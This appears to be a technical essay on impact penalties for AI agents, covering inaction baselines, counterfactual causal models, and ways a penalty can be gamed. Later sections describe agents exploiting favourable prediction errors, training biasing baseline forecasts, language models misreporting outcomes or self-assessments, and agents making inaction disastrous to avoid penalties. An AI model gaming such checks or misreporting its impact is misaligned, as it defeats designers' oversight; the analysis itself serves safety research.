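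A simpler check is to give a model the wrong actions. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) does this with a 350-million-parameter model, comparing its prediction error when given the correct actions with its error when the actions are shuffled between examples. If the two errors are about equal, the model is ignoring the action, so its baseline would be much the same as its prediction for whatever the agent did. A model can pass this check and still predict the noop badly, because noops may be only a small part of the test data.

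Language-model agents that write software face a similar prediction problem, because a change to one program can break others that depend on it. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which components a change would break. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of predicted breakages that were real with the share of real breakages that were predicted, and is 1 for a perfect forecast. On artificial software systems it hadn't seen, the model scored 0.571, compared with 0.431 for a standard method that predicts that everything connected to the changed component will break.

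The training also helped agents act better. On real software libraries, the trained agent identified 50% of the affected components in advance, up from 28%, but still missed the other half. The average number left broken fell from 0.39 to 0.31. Su and colleagues also found that forecasts with the same F1 score could lead to decisions of different quality, because some errors matter more than others.

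Their forecasts effectively use the starting state as the baseline, because they count a component as broken by a change if its condition differs from what it was before. This avoids the hardest part, which is predicting what would have happened without the change. In a live system, where other programmers are making changes too, the component might have broken anyway.

### Making the agent inactive at random

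Designers can obtain better data on inaction by starting idle periods at random times and having the agent do nothing until each period ends. The timing is independent of the alarm, so the alarm rings in about half of the idle periods, and damage follows in about 20% of all idle periods, which is the correct average. The idle periods also supply data from states that follow inaction, and they let designers compare the model's rollouts with what actually happened.

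The idle periods have to be long enough for the predictions they are meant to support. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being a noop, a run of five would begin at only about one step in three million. Designers would do better to insert noops in blocks. Starting a ten-step block with a probability of 5% at each active step would leave the agent idle a third of the time. Keeping it idle only 5% of the time would require a probability of about 0.5%.

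Ten-step blocks of inaction reveal little about longer periods. Learning the full inaction baseline requires data from entire episodes in which the agent never acts. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody switches the AI on, requires data from days when it stays off, which could be chosen by a coin toss each morning. Random exploration, as in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, supplies only short runs of inaction. With five actions, it produces five noops in a row about once in every 3,125 attempts.

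Random idle periods show only what happens on average, so they can't by themselves show what would have happened on one particular occasion. Recording whether the alarm rang helps, because the idle periods then give 40% when it rings and 0% when it doesn't, and the model can use the right figure each time, but conditions that nobody records are still averaged together.

People may also respond differently to a brief pause than to lasting inactivity. Colleagues who know that the agent sometimes stops for ten minutes may wait for it to resume. A model that learns from such pauses could then repeat the mistake described earlier and predict that an idle agent would keep its whole budget.

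Designers need about 384 idle episodes to measure a 20% rate of damage to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence. If one episode in 20 is idle, the agent has to run about 7,700 episodes in total. Damage will occur in about 77 of the idle ones, and the agent might have prevented much of it. Estimating the rate of rarer events takes even more data. If 300 idle episodes pass without an accident, the true rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 episodes would have no accidents about 5% of the time.

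If designers can run only a few trials, they can concentrate them on situations the model predicts badly. Su and colleagues tried a strategy like this when choosing which software changes to test. With 100 training examples, it gave an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for random selection. Designers could choose the situations for idle periods deliberately, but they would still have to randomize whether the agent acts in each one, or the confounding could return.

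Random inaction is too dangerous to use in some settings, such as driving a car on a winding road or controlling a patient's ventilator. A supervisor who can cancel an idle period makes the trial safer but also changes the data. If the supervisor cancels every idle period in which the alarm rings, only quiet periods remain, so the logged damage rate is again 0% and no reweighting can correct it. If the supervisor cancels half of the alarm periods at random, the logged rate is about 13%. Designers can correct this by counting each remaining alarm period twice, provided that they know which periods had alarms and how likely a cancellation was.

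In a simulator, the agent can try inaction without doing real harm, and designers can restore the same state to try the noop and every other action. Su and colleagues collected their training data this way, running several changes from the same restored state so that differences in the results came from the changes, not the circumstances. *pico-WAM* (2026) tested the idea on a small model trained on expert demonstrations. Adding simulated results of actions the experts hadn't taken made the model better at ranking possible plans by their cost.

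A deployed agent can't restore the real world to an earlier state, so this method depends on how accurately the simulator shows what happens when the agent does nothing. If the programmers assumed that staff would wait for an idle agent, the simulated staff will wait in every trial, whether or not real staff would.

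## Chance events and chaotic environments

Even a perfect model of inaction can give a misleading penalty if the designers use a bad method to compare the world where the agent acts with the world where it does nothing. Suppose a fair coin flip that the agent can't affect determines whether a vase breaks. If the agent walks past the vase, the right penalty is zero, because the vase has a 50% chance of breaking whether the agent walks or does nothing.

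If the model samples one future with the walk and one without it, each with its own coin toss, then half the time the vase breaks in one future and survives in the other. If V is 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, the average absolute penalty is 0.5. Waiting for the real coin to land doesn't lower the penalty, because the average baseline is 0.5 and |V − 0.5| is 0.5 whether or not the vase breaks. Even an idle agent would receive this penalty. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* also notes in a footnote that, in a world with chance events, the stepwise penalty mixes the agent's impact with the environment's randomness.

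Damage can even receive a lower penalty than harmless behaviour. Suppose the vase has a 70% chance of breaking by itself. If the actual and baseline outcomes are sampled independently, walking past the vase has an average absolute penalty of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Smashing it has an average penalty of only 0.30, because a smashed vase differs from the baseline only when the baseline vase survives. A rule that penalises only losses correctly gives smashing the higher penalty, 0.30 against 0.21 for walking past, but it still penalises a harmless walk.

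Two other comparisons correctly give the walk no penalty. Coupled rollouts use the same coin toss in both futures, so the vases always match. The second method compares the probability of breakage with and without the walk, which is the same. Smashing the vase still has an average penalty of 0.30 under either comparison. Attainable utility is similar to the second method, because each action value is already an average over chance events.

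### Replaying the same chance events

In a simulator, designers can couple two rollouts by giving both the same random numbers, but they have to attach each number to a particular event. Otherwise, if the agent walks in only one rollout and walking uses an extra number, say to decide whether the agent slips, every later event in that rollout gets a different number from the same event in the other. A coin flipped in both rollouts may then no longer land the same way.

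Outside a simulator, the agent has to infer the chance events from what it observes. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which writes each next state as

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

Here uₜ stands for everything left to chance at that step. Once uₜ is fixed, the function f gives exactly one result. To find out what would have happened if it had done nothing, the agent works out which values of uₜ fit its observations, replaces its action with the noop, and runs f again with those values. If the vase broke as the agent walked past, the coin must have landed on the breaking side, so the vase would have broken even if the agent had not walked past.

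Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, used this procedure to train agents. Their method, counterfactually guided policy search, infers the circumstances of a logged episode and then simulates what other actions would have led to. They tested it on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent pushes three boxes onto targets and each tile looks empty 90% of the time, whatever is on it. The starting layout was the main source of chance. A model that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable puzzles, which led to inaccurate estimates of how well a policy would do. Inferring layouts from logs improved the estimates, and longer logs improved them further. Agents trained on the inferred layouts also outperformed those trained on layouts generated from scratch.

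Buesing and colleagues made the inference easier by supplying the true rules for how boxes move and showing the model the hidden layouts during training. They warn that poor inference could attribute a bad outcome to the agent's actions when chance caused it, which would make the alternatives look too good. In an impact penalty the alternative is inaction, so this mistake would make the baseline error b positive, and the penalty would be too large for damage and too small for power.

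They also prove that, with a correct model, averaging these replayed predictions over everything the agent might have observed gives the ordinary prediction. Coupling therefore leaves the average signed difference between the two worlds unchanged. In the coin example, that average is zero even with separate tosses. Coupling matters because the penalty averages the absolute differences, so a vase lost in one pair of futures doesn't cancel a vase saved in another.

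### Two causal models with the same data

To replay chance events, the agent needs the right function f, and ordinary data may never be enough to find it. Let U be 1 if the fair coin lands heads, let A be 1 if the agent walks past and 0 if it does nothing, and let Y be 1 if the vase breaks. If Y = U, walking changes nothing. But if the agent's footsteps always turn the coin over after it lands, then Y = U xor A, which is 1 when exactly one of U and A is 1.

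| Coin | Agent does nothing | Agent walks, Y = U | Agent walks, Y = U xor A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Breaks | Breaks | Survives |
| Tails | Survives | Survives | Breaks |

Under both rules, the vase breaks half the time whatever the agent does, because reversing the result of a fair coin toss leaves the odds even. An experiment that records only actions and outcomes can't distinguish the rules, because each toss happens either with the walk or without it, never both. But the absolute penalty from coupled rollouts is always 0 under Y = U and always 1 under Y = U xor A.

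An observer who saw the coin could settle the matter by checking whether heads still breaks the vase when the agent walks. Recording chance events can therefore be more useful than recording any number of extra outcomes. But designers can't record most of what they call chance, because it consists of causes nobody has identified.

Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, explain the gap by counting unknowns. Only four rules can connect a two-valued action to a two-valued outcome: copy it, reverse it, always give 0, or always give 1. Describing how often each rule applies takes three independent numbers, but experiments supply only two, the chance of breakage with the action and the chance without it. For example, an equal mixture of copying and reversing gives the same data as an equal mixture of the two constant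 rules. Experimenters could obtain the missing number if the variables were encoded in quantum systems that they could probe in superposition, but this method doesn't help with ordinary objects such as vases.

The problem arises with continuous quantities as well as coins. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives an example with two models, one in which the sign of a variable can reverse a bell-shaped random term and one in which it cannot. A bell curve centred on zero looks the same reversed, so both models again produce the same data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a question about what happened and what would have happened instead refers to two worlds at once, while every observation or experiment concerns only one.

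According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), even a causal graph, which shows what causes what, only narrows down the possible counterfactuals. Determining them requires further assumptions about the functions that relate causes to effects.

### Assumptions that settle the counterfactual

For outcomes with two values, the standard assumption is monotonicity. If acting makes breakage more likely overall, monotonicity means that acting never saves a vase that would have broken under inaction. If breakage is equally likely either way, monotonicity means that acting never changes the outcome, which selects Y = U. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the assumption "plausible (though untestable)".

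The monotonicity assumption is also lenient, because it always gives the lowest possible estimate of how often an action changes the outcome. If an action raises the chance of breakage from 0.4 to 0.6, it could be changing the outcome on anywhere between 20% and 100% of occasions, and the assumption gives 20%. That seems right for an agent that bumps a table, since bumps rarely steady a vase, but it would be wrong for a medicine that saves some patients and kills others.

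With more than two outcomes, the counterfactual can depend on an arbitrary detail of the program. Oberst and Sontag give an example that can be applied to a vase with four possible conditions.

| Condition | Probability if the agent acts | Probability if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chipped | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cracked | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Shattered | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A common way to simulate this is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and read down the list until the probabilities add up to more than that number. If the agent acts and the vase ends up chipped, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Reading down the other column with the same number gives a cracked vase. If the programmer had listed "shattered" before "cracked", the same number would give a shattered vase. Both programs match the data perfectly, but they would produce different impact penalties.

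Oberst and Sontag rule out the cracked vase with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome may change only to one that has become more likely relative to the outcome that happened. Doing nothing leaves the chance of a chip, the actual outcome, unchanged. It makes a crack less likely and shattering more than twice as likely, so the condition excludes a crack but allows shattering.

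Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It scores each possible next state by adding a random number to the logarithm of the state's probability, then selects the state with the highest score. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the model selects each state with exactly that probability. To replay an event, the program keeps only random numbers that reproduce the observed result, then recalculates the scores with the noop's probabilities. The method needs only transition probabilities, so designers could add it to any world model with discrete states.

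Gumbel-max replay fails even in the coin example if applied carelessly. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that if no state could have followed both the real action and the alternative, the replay is just an ordinary prediction. A full state includes the agent's position, which is by the door after a step and by the wall after a noop, so no full state can follow both. Even after the vase broke, the model would give it a 50% chance of surviving under inaction, and the false penalty of 0.5 would return. Designers can avoid this by giving the vase its own random numbers that don't depend on the agent's position.

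Over a long run, the two histories can diverge so much that even using separate random numbers preserves little similarity between them. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the alternative history to actions that keep it connected with the observed one. An impact penalty can't use this restriction because its alternative history must consist of noops, even if they break that connection.

Another response is to calculate a range of counterfactual probabilities instead of choosing one causal model. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20¹⁰⁰ possible functions, too many to check one by one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas that give the range directly. In one of its examples, a state has a 60% chance of leading to a certain outcome. After an observation made elsewhere in the process, the Gumbel-max model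 raises this to 65%, even though the same outcome could have occurred in the observed case and didn't. Without further assumptions, the range is 0 to 100%.

A range that wide is useless for a penalty, because if designers assumed the worst case, almost any action in an uncertain world could incur the full penalty. Lally and colleagues narrow the range with counterfactual stability and a second condition. Under the second condition, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the other world, and seeing that a possible outcome didn't occur can't make it more likely there. In the example, the range shrinks to a single value, 60%. But for the coin, these conditions rule out Y = U xor A, so the narrower range gives no protection if that is the true rule.

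A deployed agent would also have to estimate the transition probabilities from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the formulas to probabilities known only to lie within an interval. The paper describes a sepsis model in which changing one dose seems to prevent a bad outcome, while other models that fit the same data predict the bad outcome regardless. An impact baseline is also uncertain both because the data are limited and because different causal models can fit them.

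In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) subtract the actual result from the expected result of a different action, given everything observed. This difference is very close to an impact penalty. In one simulated sepsis case where treatment failed, they estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled an AI assistant at step 10. This estimate depends on assuming a form of monotonicity for the chance events. Every Markov decision process has a causal model that satisfies this assumption, so data from the process can never contradict it.

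### Comparing probabilities

Designers can avoid choosing a causal model by comparing how likely each outcome is with and without the action. Both coin rules then give a penalty of zero. The drawback is that an action that determines which vases break, but not how many, counts as having no impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein defend that result with the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They argue that the AI's impact should still count as low, since many minor things could have swung such an election. In their view, impact depends on what someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

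Grouping worlds by a list of chosen facts makes their probabilities comparable. Without this step, the comparison would fail because a complete description of a world with the AI switched on never matches one with it switched off. The careless Gumbel-max replay fails for the same reason.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main formula has its own weakness, because it takes the largest gap in probability for any complete combination of facts. Suppose the AI raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.9, and the list includes 20 unrelated facts that behave like fair coins. Each complete combination is then very unlikely, and the largest gap is 0.8/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The formula would give a high value for an AI that forced the world into one particular combination, but a value near zero for the disaster. Adding up the gaps for all combinations and halving the total gives 0.8. Armstrong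 and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and this could be one.

Estimating whole distributions also takes a lot of simulation. The scoring rule in *SafeLife 1.0* compares 1,000 successive states from a run with the agent to 1,000 from a run without it, because a single state is a poor baseline in a chaotic grid. Even two runs without the agent differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error falls with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. Using successive states from one run assumes that the run passes through all typical conditions. That is reasonable for cells that keep dying and regrowing, but a broken vase stays broken, so one run can show only one of the two possible outcomes.

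The penalty is also too small when the agent's model is vague, as with the market crash that the AI couldn't foresee. Suppose an action raises the chance of damage from 0.1 to 0.9, but the model predicts 0.4 without the action and 0.6 with it. The penalty is then 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the model were equally vague about everything, designers could compensate by multiplying the penalty's weight, β, by four. But a model is likely to be vaguer about markets and people than about vases, so a weight that is right for markets would be far too high for vases.

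A vague model can also pass an accuracy test. Suppose pulling a lever raises the chance of damage from 0.1 to 0.9 on half of all machines and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 on the rest. A model that doesn't distinguish between the machines predicts 0.4 without the pull and 0.6 with it, and both averages are correct. The absolute penalty should be 0.8 on the first half and 0.4 on the rest, which averages 0.6. The model gives 0.2 for every machine because the reductions cancel half of the increases.

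### Predictive skill and the size of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein see it as an advantage that an AI's ignorance shrinks its penalty for accidental effects. Lindner and colleagues worry, however, that an agent that predicts very well can trace a large effect to every action in a chaotic environment, so the penalty stops it from acting.

Both claims imply that better prediction tends to increase a penalty that compares probabilities. If a model's probabilities are right on average, as with the lever, extra information either raises the average absolute penalty or leaves it unchanged, because fewer opposite effects cancel. The papers differ on whether this is desirable. Lindner and colleagues don't want designers to limit an agent's predictions, since the agent needs them to avoid side effects.

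They also make different comparisons. Lindner and colleagues use a general formula that compares states. In a chaotic world, the state after an action differs greatly from the baseline, whether or not anyone could have predicted how. The table gives the average absolute penalty for three cases. In the storm, walking disturbs the air enough to give the vase a fresh 50% chance of breaking. In the last column, the action raises the chance of damage from 0.1 to 0.9 and never prevents any.

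| Comparison | Unaffected coin | Chaotic storm | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately sampled futures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Coupled rollouts with the right causal model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probabilities, chance events unforeseen | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probabilities, chance events foreseen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probabilities, vague model | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Better prediction doesn't raise every penalty. With separately sampled futures, an agent that learned to predict the coin flip would stop penalizing itself for the result, and the 0.5 in the first column would fall to 0. The worry of Lindner and colleagues applies to the storm, because there a skilled predictor correctly finds that walking determines which vases break, though nobody can use that fact without a forecast of the storm.

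The penalty works as Armstrong and Levinstein hope when the agent can't foresee the storm but knows the results of its deliberate actions. Nothing guarantees that the agent will have this combination of knowledge and ignorance, or keep it. If designers choose β while storms are unpredictable and the agent later learns to forecast them, the penalty for an ordinary walk rises from zero to 0.5β.

Describing the world more coarsely can reduce this sensitivity. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts total demand for a shop without modelling every customer. Similarly, if the storm gives each of 100 vases a fresh 50% chance of breaking, about 50 of them end up in a different condition, but the total number broken changes by only about 5.6 on average. Lindner and colleagues caution that chaos can still affect coarse features, such as the weather, and that an advanced agent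 might switch to finer features to predict better, taking the level of detail out of the designers' control.

Armstrong and Levinstein's ideal-reasoner version of the penalty depends less on what the AI itself can foresee, although the AI still has to estimate the reasoner's conclusions. It measures how much randomly chosen data about the future the reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. A small sample would be enough if the AI had reorganised the world, because it would have left traces almost everywhere, but chaos would hide the traces if it had only made a breakfast. As published, the measure rises as the AI becomes harder to detect, so designers would have to invert it before using it as a penalty.

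Lindner and colleagues would rely on the deviation measure to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't. It usually doesn't matter if an agent changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the agent caused a hurricane. They also point out that a high penalty for unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, reduces an agent's usefulness less than a high penalty for moving. If the measure could tell an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane, the agent could predict as well as it can and still walk across a room. But the measure would then need some notion of which changes are bad, and impact penalties were supposed to work without one.

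## How mispredictions come to favour the agent

The agent's penalty depends on its own forecast of what would happen if it did nothing, so some wrong forecasts bring it more reward than correct ones. As before, a positive b increases the agent's reward under a power penalty, and a negative b does so under a losses-only penalty.

Mispredictions can come to favour the agent without anyone intending it. The agent may move to states where its model happens to err in its favour. Training may push the model towards predictions that lower the penalty. An agent that states its forecast in words may give a convenient answer. The agent may also change the world so that doing nothing really would be disastrous, and then even a correct forecast reduces the penalty.

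In a footnote, Naiff and Goel assume that the agent does not tamper with its own world model to cheat itself. They compare such cheating to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever computes its reward. But an agent that leaves its world model alone could still receive too small a penalty in all four of these ways.

### Choosing states with favourable errors

The agent in the earlier example would hold 3 units of computing capacity if it did nothing and holds 9 after acting, so its true gain is 6. In any one state, its forecast of inaction is the same for every action it considers. If b is 1, the penalty is 5 for a gain of 6 and 3 for a gain of 4. The difference is still 2, so a chance error in the baseline favours neither action.

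But the agent also chooses which states to visit, so the errors can favour it even if they average zero over all states. Suppose ten data centres would each give it the same 6 units, and the model's errors about inaction vary independently between them, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit. The agent goes where the predicted penalty is lowest, which is where b is largest. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.5, so the agent is penalised for a gain of about 4.5 units instead of 6. With a hundred data centres, the largest error averages 2.5, and the agent is penalised for a gain of about 3.5.

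An agent that prefers low predicted penalties will find the favourable errors without intending to or knowing that they are errors, and a better search will find larger ones. The agent gains less when the errors are similar from place to place. If every pair of the ten errors has a correlation of 0.75, the average advantage falls by half, to about 0.8.

Scarce data make the problem worse. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of ten familiar places and 2 in each of ten unfamiliar ones. The error most favourable to the agent then averages 0.3 among the familiar places and 3.1 among the unfamiliar ones, so the penalty steers the agent towards the places where its model has the least data.

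In ordinary planning, experience partly corrects mispredictions. If a model overrates an action, the agent takes it and gets a worse result than predicted, and the model learns from that. A forecast that overrates inaction isn't corrected this way, because the agent came to that state to act and never observes what doing nothing would have led to. Random idle periods would show this, but only in the states where they happen.

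The calculation holds for any model with random errors, but the published impact-penalty experiments did not measure the effect. The nearest evidence concerns the predicted results of acting. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Those errors differ from action to action, so an agent can select favourable ones by choosing among the actions available in its current state.

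### Training that trades accuracy for a lower penalty

A neural network learns by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would alter a total called the loss, then shifts each number in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss includes the penalty, and the program traces the penalty back through the forecast of inaction, training adjusts the world model to make the penalty small as well as to predict accurately.

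Let p be the share of the training data in which the agent did nothing, G the true gain in power, and w the weight of the penalty in the loss. The part of the loss that depends on the baseline error is

p·b² + w·(G − b)

Raising b by a small amount saves w per unit in penalty and costs 2pb per unit in accuracy. The two balance at

b = w/(2p)

and b stops at G, where the penalty is already zero. The table uses w = 0.1 and a true gain of 6.

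| Share of noop data | Baseline error b | Gain the agent pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 5 |
| 1% | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 0 |

The bias grows as noop data becomes scarcer, and a capable agent produces very little noop data. The problem would be hard to detect from an overall accuracy score. In the 5% row, the bias adds only 0.05 to the average squared error, although every forecast of what follows inaction is off by a full unit.

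The formula assumes a single b everywhere. A large network can do better by staying accurate where it has noop data and letting its predictions drift where it has none. Suppose the agent often stands idle in the kitchen but never in the data centre. Then p is zero in the data centre, and the error there can reach 6 even if the model perfectly predicts what happens when the agent is idle in the kitchen.

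Under a losses-only rule, the predicted baseline drifts towards a state in which the damage would have happened anyway. Under the absolute rule, it drifts towards whatever state the agent brought about, since the penalty is zero when the baseline matches that state.

Depending on how the designers connect the parts, the training program can automatically make mispredictions drift in the agent's favour, even if neither the agent nor the designers want this. The existing impact-penalty experiments avoided the drift because Krakovna and colleagues took noop outcomes from a simulator, and Turner and colleagues learned their action values from the auxiliary rewards alone. There is therefore no experimental evidence for the drift in an impact penalty, only an algebraic argument.

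Some current designs would be exposed to this bias, however. Wang and colleagues describe models that use the same parameters to predict future states and choose actions, so an update meant for the policy also changes the predictor. They also describe models that keep only the information needed to predict rewards and values. Training such a model to predict rewards correctly doesn't train it to make them large, so it wouldn't cause this bias. But the model might leave out details of what would happen if the agent did nothing, if those details never matter to the task.

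Developers can introduce the same bias when they choose between trained agents. If they train ten agents with separate predictors and keep the one with the highest penalised reward, they favour the agent whose prediction errors lower its penalty the most. If the agents are otherwise equal, the chosen agent's error is again about 1.5 standard deviations above average.

### What language models say about a world without them

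Designers could ask a language-model agent how much computing capacity it would have had if it had done nothing, and use the answer as the baseline in the penalty. If the agent answers 8 when the true figure is 3, the penalty falls from 6 to 1. Reinforcement learning would then reward the false answer directly, because the answer is one of the agent's actions.

Mispredictions could grow quickly under the method Howe and Carroll (2025) used to train a language model in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and marked the highest-scoring one as an example to follow and the lowest-scoring one as an example to avoid. If 16 answers about the baseline varied with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the penalty alone decided their scores, the answer to follow would be about 1.8 units above the average. The next round would start from there. Unless someone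 also scores the answers for accuracy, nothing stops this drift until the penalty reaches zero.

Howe and Carroll studied motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts from a desired conclusion and looks for support. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and the others each rewarded it for recommending one kind of choice: the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. They then gave each trained model written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and distorted them more, according to a larger model that scored the reasoning from 1 to 5. One of the researchers scored 50 cases by hand and came within a point of the larger model in 46.

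One of the trained models argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and lead to change. This is a self-serving forecast of an action's effects, and an agent could just as easily argue that the harm would have happened anyway. But nobody asked the models what would happen if they did nothing. The main set-up may also have encouraged excuses, since the models had to say what they thought the correct response was before they worked through the principles. When the models were told only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

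Models can also rate their own actions more favourably without any such training. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. The effect was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

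The bias was larger for bad work than for good. When models rated the correctness of code patches, their score for telling working patches from failing ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 to 0.89 if the model rated its own patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 in the next. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

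A risk rating involves an implicit comparison with not acting, so this bears on impact penalties more closely than most work on self-assessment does, but it doesn't show which side of the comparison shifts. A model that underrates the harm of leaking documents may misjudge what the leak will do, or it may assume that the documents would have become public anyway.

Studies of overconfidence examine how agents judge the results of acting. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents estimated the chance that they had succeeded at a task they had just finished. The most overconfident model estimated 77% when its true success rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work reduced their overconfidence but did not eliminate it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident,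 and that newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), research agents reported success after experiments that had clearly failed.

In the notation of the penalties, these agents overrate V, what they have after acting, but not the baseline B. Suppose a machine would be worth 9 if left alone, and an agent's repair leaves it worth 6, but the agent believes the repaired machine is worth 10. A penalty that counts only losses is then 0 instead of 3. A power penalty would be larger if an agent overrated what it had gained, so the same overconfidence can work for or against the agent.

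Only two of the studies asked models directly about a world without AI. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long people would have needed for the tasks in 100,000 conversations. Nobody knows the true times, so Anthropic checked the method on 1,000 software tickets with recorded times. The rank correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.50 for the developers, who knew the projects far better. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and overestimated on the whole.

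The research organisation METR ran a similar analysis in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). The model GPT-5 read records of staff working with the coding agent Claude Code and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. In most of 34 test cases, its estimate was longer than a person's.

Self-interest is a poor explanation for these errors, even though they look like agents taking too much credit. GPT-5 was judging another company's product, and the software tickets were not Claude's work. METR lists simpler causes, such as the judge's tendency to count a task as a success unless the user objected. The judge also read each session separately, so it missed work that a later session undid. The errors also don't always favour the agent. Predicting that work would have gone badly without the AI sets a low baseline, which hides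 damage but makes a gain in power look larger.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. People and agents built on Llama-3.3-70B played a game in pairs and divided credit for good outcomes and blame for bad ones. The agents showed a smaller self-serving bias than the people did, but they also chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, which leaves little room for any bias to appear.

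Language models may also answer such questions badly without being biased. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits tended either to be far larger than necessary or to leave the answer the same, and telling the models to predict their own behaviour first did not help much.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that a model would make biased statements about what happens if it does nothing, whether or not it intends to deceive. To settle the question, researchers would need to ask a model what would have happened without it while its reward depends on the answer, which none of these experiments did.

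### Making inaction disastrous

An agent can also escape a penalty when its forecasts are perfect. In the winding-road example from Krakovna and colleagues, inaction leads to a crash, so spilling coffee incurs no penalty. Let V be 10 for a car in good order, 9 with coffee on the seats, and 0 after a crash. Each cell of the table gives the losses-only penalty followed by the absolute penalty, both computed with a stepwise baseline.

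| Situation | Value if the agent does nothing | Careful driving | Spilling the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 10 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Bend | 0 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 9 |

On the bend, the losses-only rule does not penalise the spilled coffee, or any other damage short of a crash. The absolute rule is worse. Its penalty is 10 for saving the car and 9 for saving it with stained seats, which gives the agent a reason to spill the coffee. A baseline error of −10 on the straight road would have the same effect, but on the bend b is zero, because the car really would crash.

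An agent can create such a situation. Suppose the car starts out parked, and if the agent pulls out onto the road and then does nothing, the car will crash eight steps later. As with the vase placed on the belt, a stepwise baseline without rollouts never penalises the agent for setting up the crash.

Inaction rollouts penalise the set-up if they are long enough. A ten-step rollout ends with a wrecked car if the agent pulls out and a parked car if it doesn't, so the penalty for pulling out is 10. A five-step rollout ends before the crash, so the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rollout value gives a penalty of 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3.

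Once the agent has incurred this penalty, however, fetching the coffee still adds nothing to it, just as closing the front door did not reduce the shopping agent's penalty. The penalty is the same whether the agent drives carefully or carelessly. If the trip is worth more to the agent than the penalty, the agent accepts the penalty and can then do almost any damage without adding to it.

The full inaction baseline would penalise the agent for the coffee, because the car would still be parked if the agent had never acted. Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, since inaction from the start then also leads to a crash.

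Under a power penalty, too, an agent can gain by doing nothing. Suppose the agent places an order that will deliver 6 units of computing capacity unless someone cancels it. Once the order is placed, the units will arrive even if the agent takes a noop, so a stepwise baseline without rollouts never penalises them. Rollouts from the moment of the order predict 9 units if the agent places it and 3 if it doesn't, so the penalty covers all 6.

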